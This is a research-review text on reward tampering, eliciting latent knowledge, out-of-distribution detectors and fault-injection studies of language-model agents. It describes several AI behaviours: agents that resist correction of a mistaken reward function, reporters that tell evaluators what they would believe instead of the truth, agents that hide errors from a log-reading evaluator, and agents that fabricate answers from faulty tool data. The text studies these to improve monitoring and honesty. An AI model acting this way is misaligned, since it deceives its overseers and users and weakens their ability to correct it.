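None of the four agents is mistaken about the box. A better monitor would not change the reward-seeking agent's behavior, because that agent already knows its reward is false and has no reason to act on an alarm.

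### Judging the future by present values

One reply is that an agent should predict the outcome of each plan and score that outcome with its present reward function. Such an agent would gain nothing by replacing the function with one that gives higher rewards, because it would score that plan with the present function too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces this idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007.

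Their example is a grid world in which the agent should gather diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user in the grid will correct the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

If an agent with present values takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, it avoids both the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect, it has no reason to avoid the user or use the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds. An agent with present values can therefore resist correction of a mistaken reward function as well as tampering with it. These results assume, among other things, that changing the reward function has no other effect on the world.

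Everitt and colleagues treat false inputs to the reward function as a separate problem. Suppose a robot guarding a diamond has two plans. Guarding the door gives a 90% chance that the diamond stays and the camera shows it. Taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens gives a 99% chance that the camera shows a diamond, but only a 20% chance that the real one stays. A robot that scores the predicted camera image prefers the photograph, by 0.99 to 0.90, even if it uses its present reward function, whereas one that scores the diamond's predicted location prefers to guard the door, by 0.90 to 0.20.

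So an agent loses the motive to forge its inputs only if its values apply to the world it models and not to the images it receives. Bill Hibbard proposed utility functions of this kind. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that they need an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-deception. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

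That is a fair answer about motive, but it does not help an agent notice someone else's forgery. If a burglar tapes the photograph over the lens and the robot has no other view of the room, the robot will infer that the diamond is safe, even if its model is right about everything else. It will therefore do nothing, although it wants the real diamond to stay.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat feedback as evidence about the reward their designers intended. Such an agent has no incentive to falsify the feedback, only to make it more informative. But because the agent never observes the intended reward, it can't learn from data how the feedback relates to that reward. The designer has to specify the relation, and a model of a reasonably rational user does not describe feedback that has passed through a corrupted channel. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially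 intelligent agents* is more pessimistic about whether agents would lack the incentive to falsify feedback, and concludes that the problem remains unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain level of ability.

### The diamond and the camera

Finding the diamond's real location inside a learned model is much harder than saying that a robot should value it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an AI that runs a vault. The AI includes a predictor that takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they should like best. The AI already plans by present values, but those values apply to videos rather than to the diamond's location.

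Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them may let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera while the predicted video still looks perfect. Yet to predict that video correctly, the predictor probably had to work out what would happen to the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to report what it has worked out.

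The obvious method is to add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. A "direct translator" would put the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. A "human simulator" would give the answer that a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows it in place, the translator would answer that the diamond is gone, while the simulator would answer that it is safe. If people made mistakes in the training answers, the simulator would score higher because it would reproduce them.

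### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples do not show that a method would usually fail.

Several proposals try to improve the training answers. People could tamper with the camera themselves and then label the videos, since they would know about tricks that other viewers miss. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could invent. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but this might take far more computing than training the predictor did. People could also adopt the AI's model of the world as their own, but that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, a problem Christiano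 and colleagues call an ontology mismatch.

Other proposals penalise the human simulator for being complex or slow. Training could favour simpler reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor is complicated enough, translating its calculations could be more complicated than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues think penalising slow reporters is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but this runs into a similar problem.

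Another idea is to favour reporters that use only the early stages of the predictor's calculation, since the finished video comes last. The counterexample is a thief who first disables the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible will therefore say that the diamond is safe. Checking that answers are consistent across many videos would make a bad reporter easier to catch, but it might learn to give consistent answers. Christiano and colleagues had not settled whether that would be harder than answering truthfully. At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

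Even a perfect translator can report only what the predictor has inferred. *Is ELK enough?* describes plans that contain all the information needed to locate the diamond, yet some reasonable predictors would lead to the answer "Yes" wherever the diamond was. This may be because a predictor trained only on camera images does not need to track a diamond that no longer affects those images. Researchers have since built a dataset based on the vault scenario to test detectors.

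### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

The human simulator is one example of a general problem with feedback from people who cannot see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer while a human evaluator sees only a log file. Suppose a software installation fails half the time, and the evaluator gives 1 for an apparent success and 0 for an error. An agent that leaves error messages in the log averages 0.5. If it hides them, every log looks clean, and its score depends on how much the evaluator trusts a clean log. An evaluator who thinks a clean log means success 80% of the time gives it an average of 0.8, although it still succeeds only half the time.

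The paper calls this deceptive inflation. If the evaluator is more suspicious, hiding errors no longer helps the agent, but this can cause the opposite problem, which the paper calls overjustification. The agent fills the log with detail to prove that it succeeded, even though the evaluator would rather not read that detail.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the ELK problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely. An agent that sees a 70% chance of rain and says "rain" is honest even if the day stays dry. They prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest and truthful answers are the same, so rewarding correct answers might seem enough to elicit honest ones.

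Their main theorems show that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. They also show that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answers, because nothing in the training data distinguishes it from an honest one.

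In one example, an AI that reports the weather learns that its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If the evaluator checks its answers against another weather station, the AI's best strategy is to ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from other measurements. But if the evaluator has only the jammed gauge, "no wind" scores highest, so training rewards the AI for not reporting the corruption it has detected.

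The second theorem shows that training can go wrong, but not how often. It applies to methods that judge agents by their behaviour and have no preference among equally capable agents, so it does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatches. They do not propose a solution.

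*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make models generalise in the right direction. During training, it tells a language model how reliable the current evaluator is, and varies that reliability. In use, it asks the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The paper cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that their internal states contain information about truth, so models may already have some of the knowledge the method needs. But training includes no ideal evaluator, so a model could learn to answer as if for a very careful person, who might still believe a corrupted camera feed.

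## Tests of learned detectors on unfamiliar and degraded inputs

Nobody can write a simple equation for what a moving robot's camera should show next, the way they can for a tank's level. So engineers train detectors on ordinary inputs and have them raise an alarm when a new input looks different from them. These detectors miss corruption that leaves the input looking ordinary.

### How a detector scores an input

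Many image detectors start from a classifier, a neural network that sorts images into known classes. The network reduces an image to a list of numbers called features, then uses them to compute a score fⱼ, called a logit, for each class j. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pⱼ = exp(fⱼ) / Σ exp(fᵢ)

The simplest detector flags an image if the classifier's largest softmax probability is low. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 0.94, so the image would probably pass. Logits of 10, 7 and 6 give the same 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score, −ln Σ exp(fᵢ), where fᵢ are the logits, also reflects their overall size, and is −4.1 in the first case and −10.1 in the second. Classifiers tend to produce larger logits for images like those they trained on, so the image with an energy of −4.1 is more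 suspicious.

Other detectors measure how far an image's features, z, are from those of the training images. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

M = minⱼ (z − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μⱼ)

Here μⱼ is the average feature list for class j, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how features normally vary around those averages. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, an image 2 units from the nearest average along the first feature scores 4. An image 1 unit away along the second scores 100, because that feature rarely varies that much. Nearest-neighbour detectors instead measure the distance to the closest training images, so they don't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its average.

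An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Their outputs are usually similar on inputs like their training data and may differ on other inputs, so the amount they differ can also serve as a score.

A generative model learns how probable each possible image is, so it can be used to flag improbable images, but this method can miss unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2018 and 2019 which found that such models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. This can happen in a toy model where each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image varies independently around mid-grey, with a normal distribution. The most probable image is then plain grey, so plain grey frames from a broken camera would get the highest likelihood, even though the model would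 almost never generate one because nearly every sample is full of noise.

### Near and distant test images

Detectors do well on images that are very different from the training data and much worse on similar ones. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, 2026) tested 21 detectors on classifiers for ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set each detector's threshold to give false alarms on 5% of familiar images. With one of the most accurate classifiers, the best detector missed 1.2% of a set of plant photographs from outside the 1,000 classes. Even so, about 98% of its alarms would be false if only 1 image in 1,000 were unfamiliar. The best detector for NINCO, a set that people had checked for mislabelled images, missed 16.9%. On a new set of 655 images that are easy to confuse with the known classes, the best detector missed 65%. One shows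 a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet's original labels called an electric ray.

AUROC, the measure most papers report, can hide such differences. It is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. It averages over all thresholds, including those with far more false alarms than anyone would accept. The best AUROC was 0.84 on the new set and 0.83 on an older one, but the best detectors missed 65% of the new set and 48% of the older one.

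Larger classifiers helped only a little. A network with 26 million parameters missed 80% of the images in the new set, and one with 6.7 billion missed 64%. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried vision-language models, which compare images with written descriptions. When a language model suggested names of objects similar to the known classes, the best of these systems still missed 51%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it missed 6%. The model's features therefore contained enough information to recognize the objects, but the detector needed the correct names to make full use of it.

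A classifier's features may not contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. On larger networks, using only the most informative feature directions raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one test set made detection worse on others.

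The ranking of methods also depends on the test set. For one classifier in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on textures, against 0.89 for the energy detector, but 0.64 on photographs of plants, against 0.91 for energy. A method in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) made large gains on images very unlike the training data but consistently did worse on a difficult set of images more similar to it.

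Some detectors learn to recognize a particular test set. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a detector using half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the other half. With ImageNet classifiers, its AUROC averaged 0.989. When they excluded that dataset from the fitting and used other unfamiliar datasets instead, the average fell to 0.917. With classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747. A simple score not fitted to any unfamiliar images reached 0.808 with the CIFAR-100 classifiers, so the fitting had made detection of new kinds of images worse. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results.

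Most of these tests use sharp photographs of new objects, so they provide little evidence about how detectors handle faulty cameras. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) also includes synthetic images that test specific weaknesses, such as sensor failures.

### When detection can be learned

The gap between near and distant images has a counterpart in learning theory. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a 2022 paper on whether a detector can learn from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if, for every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest its type of model can achieve as the training data grow.

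Researchers have proved that detection is not learnable if the unfamiliar data can be anything at all, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. Suppose thick fog and a failed camera produce the same grey frame. A detector should reject grey frames if camera failures are common and accept them if failures are very rare. Recordings from a working camera do not show how often cameras fail, so we cannot determine which rule is better by collecting more of them.

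Even if familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, a network of fixed size generally cannot learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar data when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Roughly speaking, a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of them. Detection can be learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough to represent almost any rule. Digital images meet the first condition, but this helps little in practice because there are about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ possible colour images of even 32 by 32 pixels.

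Fang and colleagues also consider a more realistic case with only a limited number of possible familiar datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each dataset, a single rule can be almost optimal on both that dataset and every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. They conclude that detection can be learned for images that differ clearly from the training data in content and style, but that one detector should not be expected to work everywhere.

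*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. A designer may therefore not know in advance how much data is enough.

### Valid surprises and stale readings

An accurate picture can be unfamiliar, like the one of the snow-covered road. If the camera sends a clear picture of an empty road that it took a minute ago, the observation is corrupted even though it looks ordinary.

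In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested whether eight detectors could spot obvious and subtle corruptions in the inputs of an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The inputs are eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 corrupted runs for each type of fault. The best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.997 when they added noise, set readings to zero at random, shuffled readings over time, or shifted readings and made them more variable. When they replaced each observation with one from a few steps earlier, the best AUROC was only 0.697.

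Each delayed observation is normal on its own, so a detector that checks observations one at a time cannot catch the delay. Successive delayed observations also follow the laws of motion, so the only clue is that the spacecraft seems to respond to its engines too late. A frozen reading is easier to notice if the agent expects to be moving, but not if the spacecraft has already landed. Time stamps from the sensor would reveal both faults without a learned detector, unless the fault also affected the time stamps.

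### Predicting the next observation

To notice that the engines and the motion do not match, a monitor has to take the agent's actions into account. Tom Haider and colleagues proposed such a monitor in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023). It uses an ensemble of networks that learn from normal runs to predict the next observation from the last observation and action. Each network produces several possible predictions, and the monitor's score is the squared distance from the actual observation to the closest of them:

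score = min ‖s(t+1) − ŝ(t+1)‖²

Suppose the predictions for a robot's position are 10.8, 11.1 and 11.3. The score is the squared difference between the next reading and the closest prediction, so a reading of 11.2 scores 0.01 and a reading of 14 scores 7.29. Using the closest prediction avoids alarms when several outcomes are plausible. This score is a learned version of the residual that process engineers use, and like the residual, it can miss a constant error after the first reading.

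Similar monitors can use a world model, a learned simulation that some agents already use for planning. *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) scores the mismatch between the states the model predicts and those the agent observes. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, report encouraging preliminary results from testing a prediction-based monitor in a driving simulator. These methods target faults rather than deliberate deception. Franzmeyer and colleagues showed that attacks are much harder to detect when they keep observations statistically close to normal.

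Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran the most extensive recent comparison, reported in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, including walking robots and a simple video game, with ten separately trained agents for each task. The main results cover noise, dropped readings, shifted readings and stuck actuators. Haider's monitor had an average AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.864 for ensemble disagreement, which does not check the predictions against what happened. A new detector that averages its evidence over 20 steps reached 0.958. Its advantage was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and Haider's monitor 0.827. Delayed observations were still hard to detect, and the new detector's AUROC was about 0.68 in the two tasks that included them.

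With thresholds that gave alarms on about 5% of normal steps, Haider's monitor took an average of 12.5 steps to raise its first alarm after a fault began, and the new detector took 11.1. A monitor that ignored the observations and raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps on average, so these delays are less impressive than they look. At that 5% false-alarm rate, a normal run of 1,000 steps would contain about 50 false alarms. To flag 95% of faulty steps, Haider's monitor would have to raise alarms on 22% of normal ones, and the new detector on 13%.

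The study also shows that a test can easily exaggerate detection, because many detectors' scores change during a run even when nothing is wrong. When the researchers labelled the last two thirds of fault-free runs as faulty, eight of the fifteen detectors, including Haider's, appeared to detect a fault. To avoid this, in the main results the researchers compare each score from a faulty run with the score from the same moment in a fault-free run. In the earlier spacecraft study, this correction reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

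In both studies, the researchers added the sensor faults to recordings after the runs had finished, so the agents never acted on the corrupted observations. The results show whether a monitor can distinguish faulty recordings from normal ones, but not whether its alarm would come before the agent did something harmful.

### Warning time on a simulated robot arm

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured whether alarms came early enough to prevent accidents. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 attempts. They then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 attempts with each change. An accident meant dropping the object onto the floor, or from more than 10 centimetres above the table. The sensors worked correctly throughout, so every alarm was about an unfamiliar situation rather than a corrupted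 observation.

The team tested a nearest-neighbour detector, a network that predicts sequences of observations, and Haider's monitor. By the usual measure, AUROC, they were almost equal, averaging 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90. The team then replayed each accident, stopping the arm at earlier and earlier steps until they found the last step at which stopping would have prevented it. This was on average 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change. They set each detector's threshold so that 99% of normal steps passed.

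The results for Haider's monitor were:

| Change | Accidents in 100 attempts | Preventable by stopping | Accidents with a timely alarm | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

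Averaged over the five changes, Haider's monitor gave a timely alarm for 65% of accidents, compared with 55% for the sequence predictor and 52% for the nearest-neighbour detector. Their false alarm rates were 81%, 84% and 85%, respectively. A false alarm is any alarm when there was no accident to prevent, even if the situation was unfamiliar. With the heavy box, for example, the arm still completed the task in 82 of 100 attempts, so stopping at every alarm would often have interrupted work it could do.

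The rate of timely alarms is low partly because the only fallback was to stop moving. With the moving box, stopping could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents, so even a perfect monitor could not have given timely alarms for more than 40% of them. Judging from the percentages, Haider's monitor gave a timely alarm for about 122 of the 151 preventable accidents, or 81%. A better fallback could therefore prevent more accidents with the same monitor, but it would not reduce the number of false alarms.

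Which detector worked best also depended on what had changed. The nearest-neighbour detector gave timely alarms for 92% of accidents when the box was near the table's edge, because that position was unusual. It did so for only 10% when the box was heavy, because a heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it.

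## Fault-injection experiments on language-model agents

A language-model agent perceives the world through its context, the text the model receives before it writes more. The context holds the user's request, whatever the agent reads, and everything the model has written so far. A plan the agent wrote ten steps ago is therefore also an observation, and someone can alter it. Pages and tool results can also carry hostile instructions, but these experiments use false data and altered text that nobody designed to evade a monitor.

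In fault injection, researchers corrupt an observation at a known step and record what the agent does next. The hardest cases are silent errors, where a tool returns something wrong without reporting a failure. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, limits the term to incorrect intermediate values and excludes mistakes in the agent's own planning or reasoning. A silent error may occur even when the tool itself is sound. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, attributes failures to the whole chain of agent, connecting software and tool.

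### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, the sign or the magnitude of the correct answer. Most models did much worse with the broken calculator than with none, by up to 47%, because they tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it.

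A warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. Models also did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. On this task, without any warning, GPT-4 judged 92% of outputs correctly and Command-R, a smaller model, judged 62% correctly. But warnings also made the smaller models reject many correct outputs.

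The models detected errors that changed many characters more easily than numerically large errors, and they rejected far fewer wrong outputs when the true answer was above a million. The larger models caught most errors even on problems they could not solve themselves. Arithmetic is a favourable case, however, because a model can estimate the answer, whereas it cannot check a bank balance this way.

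### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Obada Kraishan studied agents that had to notice errors partway through a longer task. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test with working simulations of systems such as file systems, trading accounts and travel booking. Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it answers, and a non-reasoning counterpart. The pairs were two settings of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3.

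Each faulty trial had one fault, which occurred once. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, the tool returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing. The analysis included 1,694 of the 1,920 trials. In the rest, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

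| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Timeout error | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing-tool error | 273 | 91.2% |
| Unknown-parameter error | 284 | 91.2% |

Agents noticed the three explicit errors almost equally often, at 91.3% overall, even though the errors call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than the content of the result. Timing does not explain the gap, because timeouts and wrong values both occurred at a median of step 2.

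The 58.8% figure overstates how well agents detect wrong values. If agents would have objected to 26.8% of results anyway, the wrong value itself caused a reaction in only about 44% of the remaining trials, compared with 88% for explicit errors. If one result in 100 were wrong in this way, only about 2% of the agents' objections would concern a wrong result. The 58.8% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 46% to 71%.

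Comparing the result with 100% is also wrong, because some faults can't be detected from the context. An agent can notice a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity, but not a balance that is 30% too high if nothing else in the context bears on it. The 58.8% figure probably covers both kinds of fault, whereas *SSCBench* included only faults that the agent could have exposed.

Kraishan had a language model judge whether the agent had noticed a fault. The judge saw one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, but was not told whether there was a fault. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. Kraishan checked the judge by coding 100 trials by hand. Their agreement was poor under a three-category scheme that separated agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).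 With a simple yes or no, they agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded, for a kappa of 0.69. That is good enough to support a gap of 32 points between explicit errors and wrong values, but less reassuring for small differences.

Whether an agent noticed a fault also did little to predict whether it recovered. Runs with a plausible wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs of the same model matched. The fault therefore seems to have had little effect on the final state of the simulated accounts and files. But this comparison can miss errors in what the agent tells the user, because the fault changed what the agent read, and an agent could leave the accounts and files correct while still reporting something false.

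Task scores don't always reveal corruption. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) injected faults modelled on real production incidents and found that the wrong value spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where it could be traced. About two thirds of those runs still passed.

### Wrong answers built on partial data

For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Gün Kaynar, Boshen Yan and Carl Kingsford examined the final answers of four agents on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, in a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had an alternative route to the correct answer. Over 2,100 runs with faults, agents answered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6% to 26%, they confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer, which the researchers call fabrication. In the rest, they reported that they could not get the data or gave no result.

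Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when a fault returned partial data. When the operating system refused permission to read a file, they fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. To test whether the returned content caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the moment of the fault the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when it returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

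"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these answers. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. It had correctly added up the rows it received but failed to notice that the tool had returned only half of them. In 91% of runs where the fault returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would not have helped much, since the same call kept returning damaged data, but the agent could have taken the other route.

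The grading of final answers is more reliable than Kraishan's coding of what agents noticed, because the judge compared each answer with the known truth. Two language-model judges agreed on 94% of runs (kappa 0.91) when grading answers, but on only 67% when classifying the agent's behaviour.

The team then added a monitor. It includes a second, stronger language model that can intervene after an error appears, and code that checks the final answer. The code tests whether the main values in the answer occur in any tool result and recomputes simple sums and averages. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer. An earlier version used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, and rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

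| Condition | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated, partial data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Instruction to be honest | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Code checks and step supervision | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |

The full monitor cut fabrication by more than a third overall but by only a sixth when the data were partial. In most of the partial-data runs it never intervened, because no error message triggered it. The code checks could not help either, because they only compare the answer with the tool's output, and a correct sum of the rows received matches that output even when other rows are missing.

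### Does written reasoning help?

When agents had to act without first writing down their reasoning (last row of the table), fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points, with an increase for every model. Yet Kraishan found that reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues tested the same models with and without written reasoning. Kraishan compared models with different training or settings, and even the ordinary versions could write a few sentences before acting. A little written reasoning may be much better than none, while long deliberation may add nothing or even distract the model.

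The measures differ too. Kraishan's reasoning models changed their next action after a fault more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 10.4 points, and recovered about equally often. Some may have noticed the fault and responded without mentioning it, which the judge would have counted as a miss. The deficit in noticing faults also varied, from 16.6 points for Qwen3 to 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and only the Qwen3 result held up well under different analyses. The removal of written reasoning is therefore the stronger evidence, and the claim that reasoning models notice less needs testing on more than three pairs of models.

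Prompts had mixed effects. When Kraishan told the Claude pair to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, detection of plausible wrong values was essentially unchanged, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. The honesty instruction in the table reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial data. Sun and colleagues' warning worked better, perhaps because their models had a single output to judge and could redo the calculation. An agent in the middle of a task has to remember to check and needs something to check against.

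### Cheap checks and going back a step

Program code can also do some of this checking without a second model. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested three such checks, mostly on agents built on small open models. One recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. Together, these two caught 96% of failed runs, with no false alarms in 63 successful ones. The third, a statistical monitor that learned from normal runs and accumulated evidence with CUSUM, caught 54%, with false alarms in 17%.

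Because Dubey wrote the checks after looking at some of these failures, a later set of 120 runs on new tasks is a fairer test. In those runs, the checks caught 93% of the failures, again with no false alarms in 64 successful runs, which is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 4.6%. The checks need a task with a known list of required calls and a total that code can recompute. The statistical monitor is more general but must be fitted to each model's normal behavior. When Dubey moved it from one model to another without refitting, its AUROC was 0.53, and refitting raised that to 0.89.

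When a check failed, the system returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and ran it again from there. Rerunning alone fixed 16% of 55 failed runs, while rerunning and telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%. The second method raised the success rate across all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. Giving the agent the values the check had found worked no better.

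But these two checks mainly catch the agent's own mistakes, such as bad arithmetic or a skipped call. Like the code checks of Kaynar and colleagues, they assume the tool results are correct. Dubey's third check, however, tests whether each result has a form that its tool can return. It caught 46% of runs with injected corruption of the context, nearly always within one step, and raised no false alarms in 1,825 normal runs. That is early enough to act on, but going back to an earlier step does not help if the tool is still broken, because the agent gets the same bad result again.

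*Outcome Monitors* tested rules about what a tool may return. The rules caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values, such as numbers and fixed fields, but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. They flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, and some of the flagged responses contained real errors. Dubey goes further, stating that a wrong value cannot be detected without an outside reference if it is plausible and well formed.

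### A changed word in the model's own answer

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes each one as input for the next. The software running the model can change a token before feeding it back.

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". The test covered 19 open models and 100 simple factual questions, with 10,100 trials per model. Cetoli measured whether the models commented on the odd word and their surprisal over the next eight tokens. The surprisal of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so unexpected tokens have high surprisal.

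Average surprisal rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54, which means the typical token after a swap was about 6% to 40% less probable than in an untouched answer. In fewer than 0.1% of replies, the model said that a word had been substituted. Depending on the model, it remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, and 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or stuck on the odd word. Models that did comment usually gave a false explanation. One claimed it had inserted the word to be playful, and another blamed a typing error in the user's question.

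The rise in surprisal does not show that the models detected the tampering without reporting it. Text after a random word is harder to predict no matter who wrote the word, so surprisal would also rise after an ordinary typing error. The size of the rise also did not match how often the models remarked on the odd word. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% after a rise of only 0.18.

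Asking models to name the substitution is also a very demanding test. Nobody had told them that words might be substituted, and a typing error is usually a better guess. The software also kept changing the word while they tried to explain, so one model wrote that "lantern is replaced with lantern". Checking whether a reply mentions the odd word at all is a fairer measure of detection. By that measure, some models did moderately well and others almost never noticed.

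An outside monitor could read the surprisal directly instead of waiting for the model to comment. Cetoli reports average rises, which do not show how many swaps a threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would cause. In Dubey's study of agent failures, removing token surprisal from the monitor's inputs did not change its AUROC. Those failures did not include altered words, so surprisal may still help detect this kind of tampering.

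### Altered reasoning

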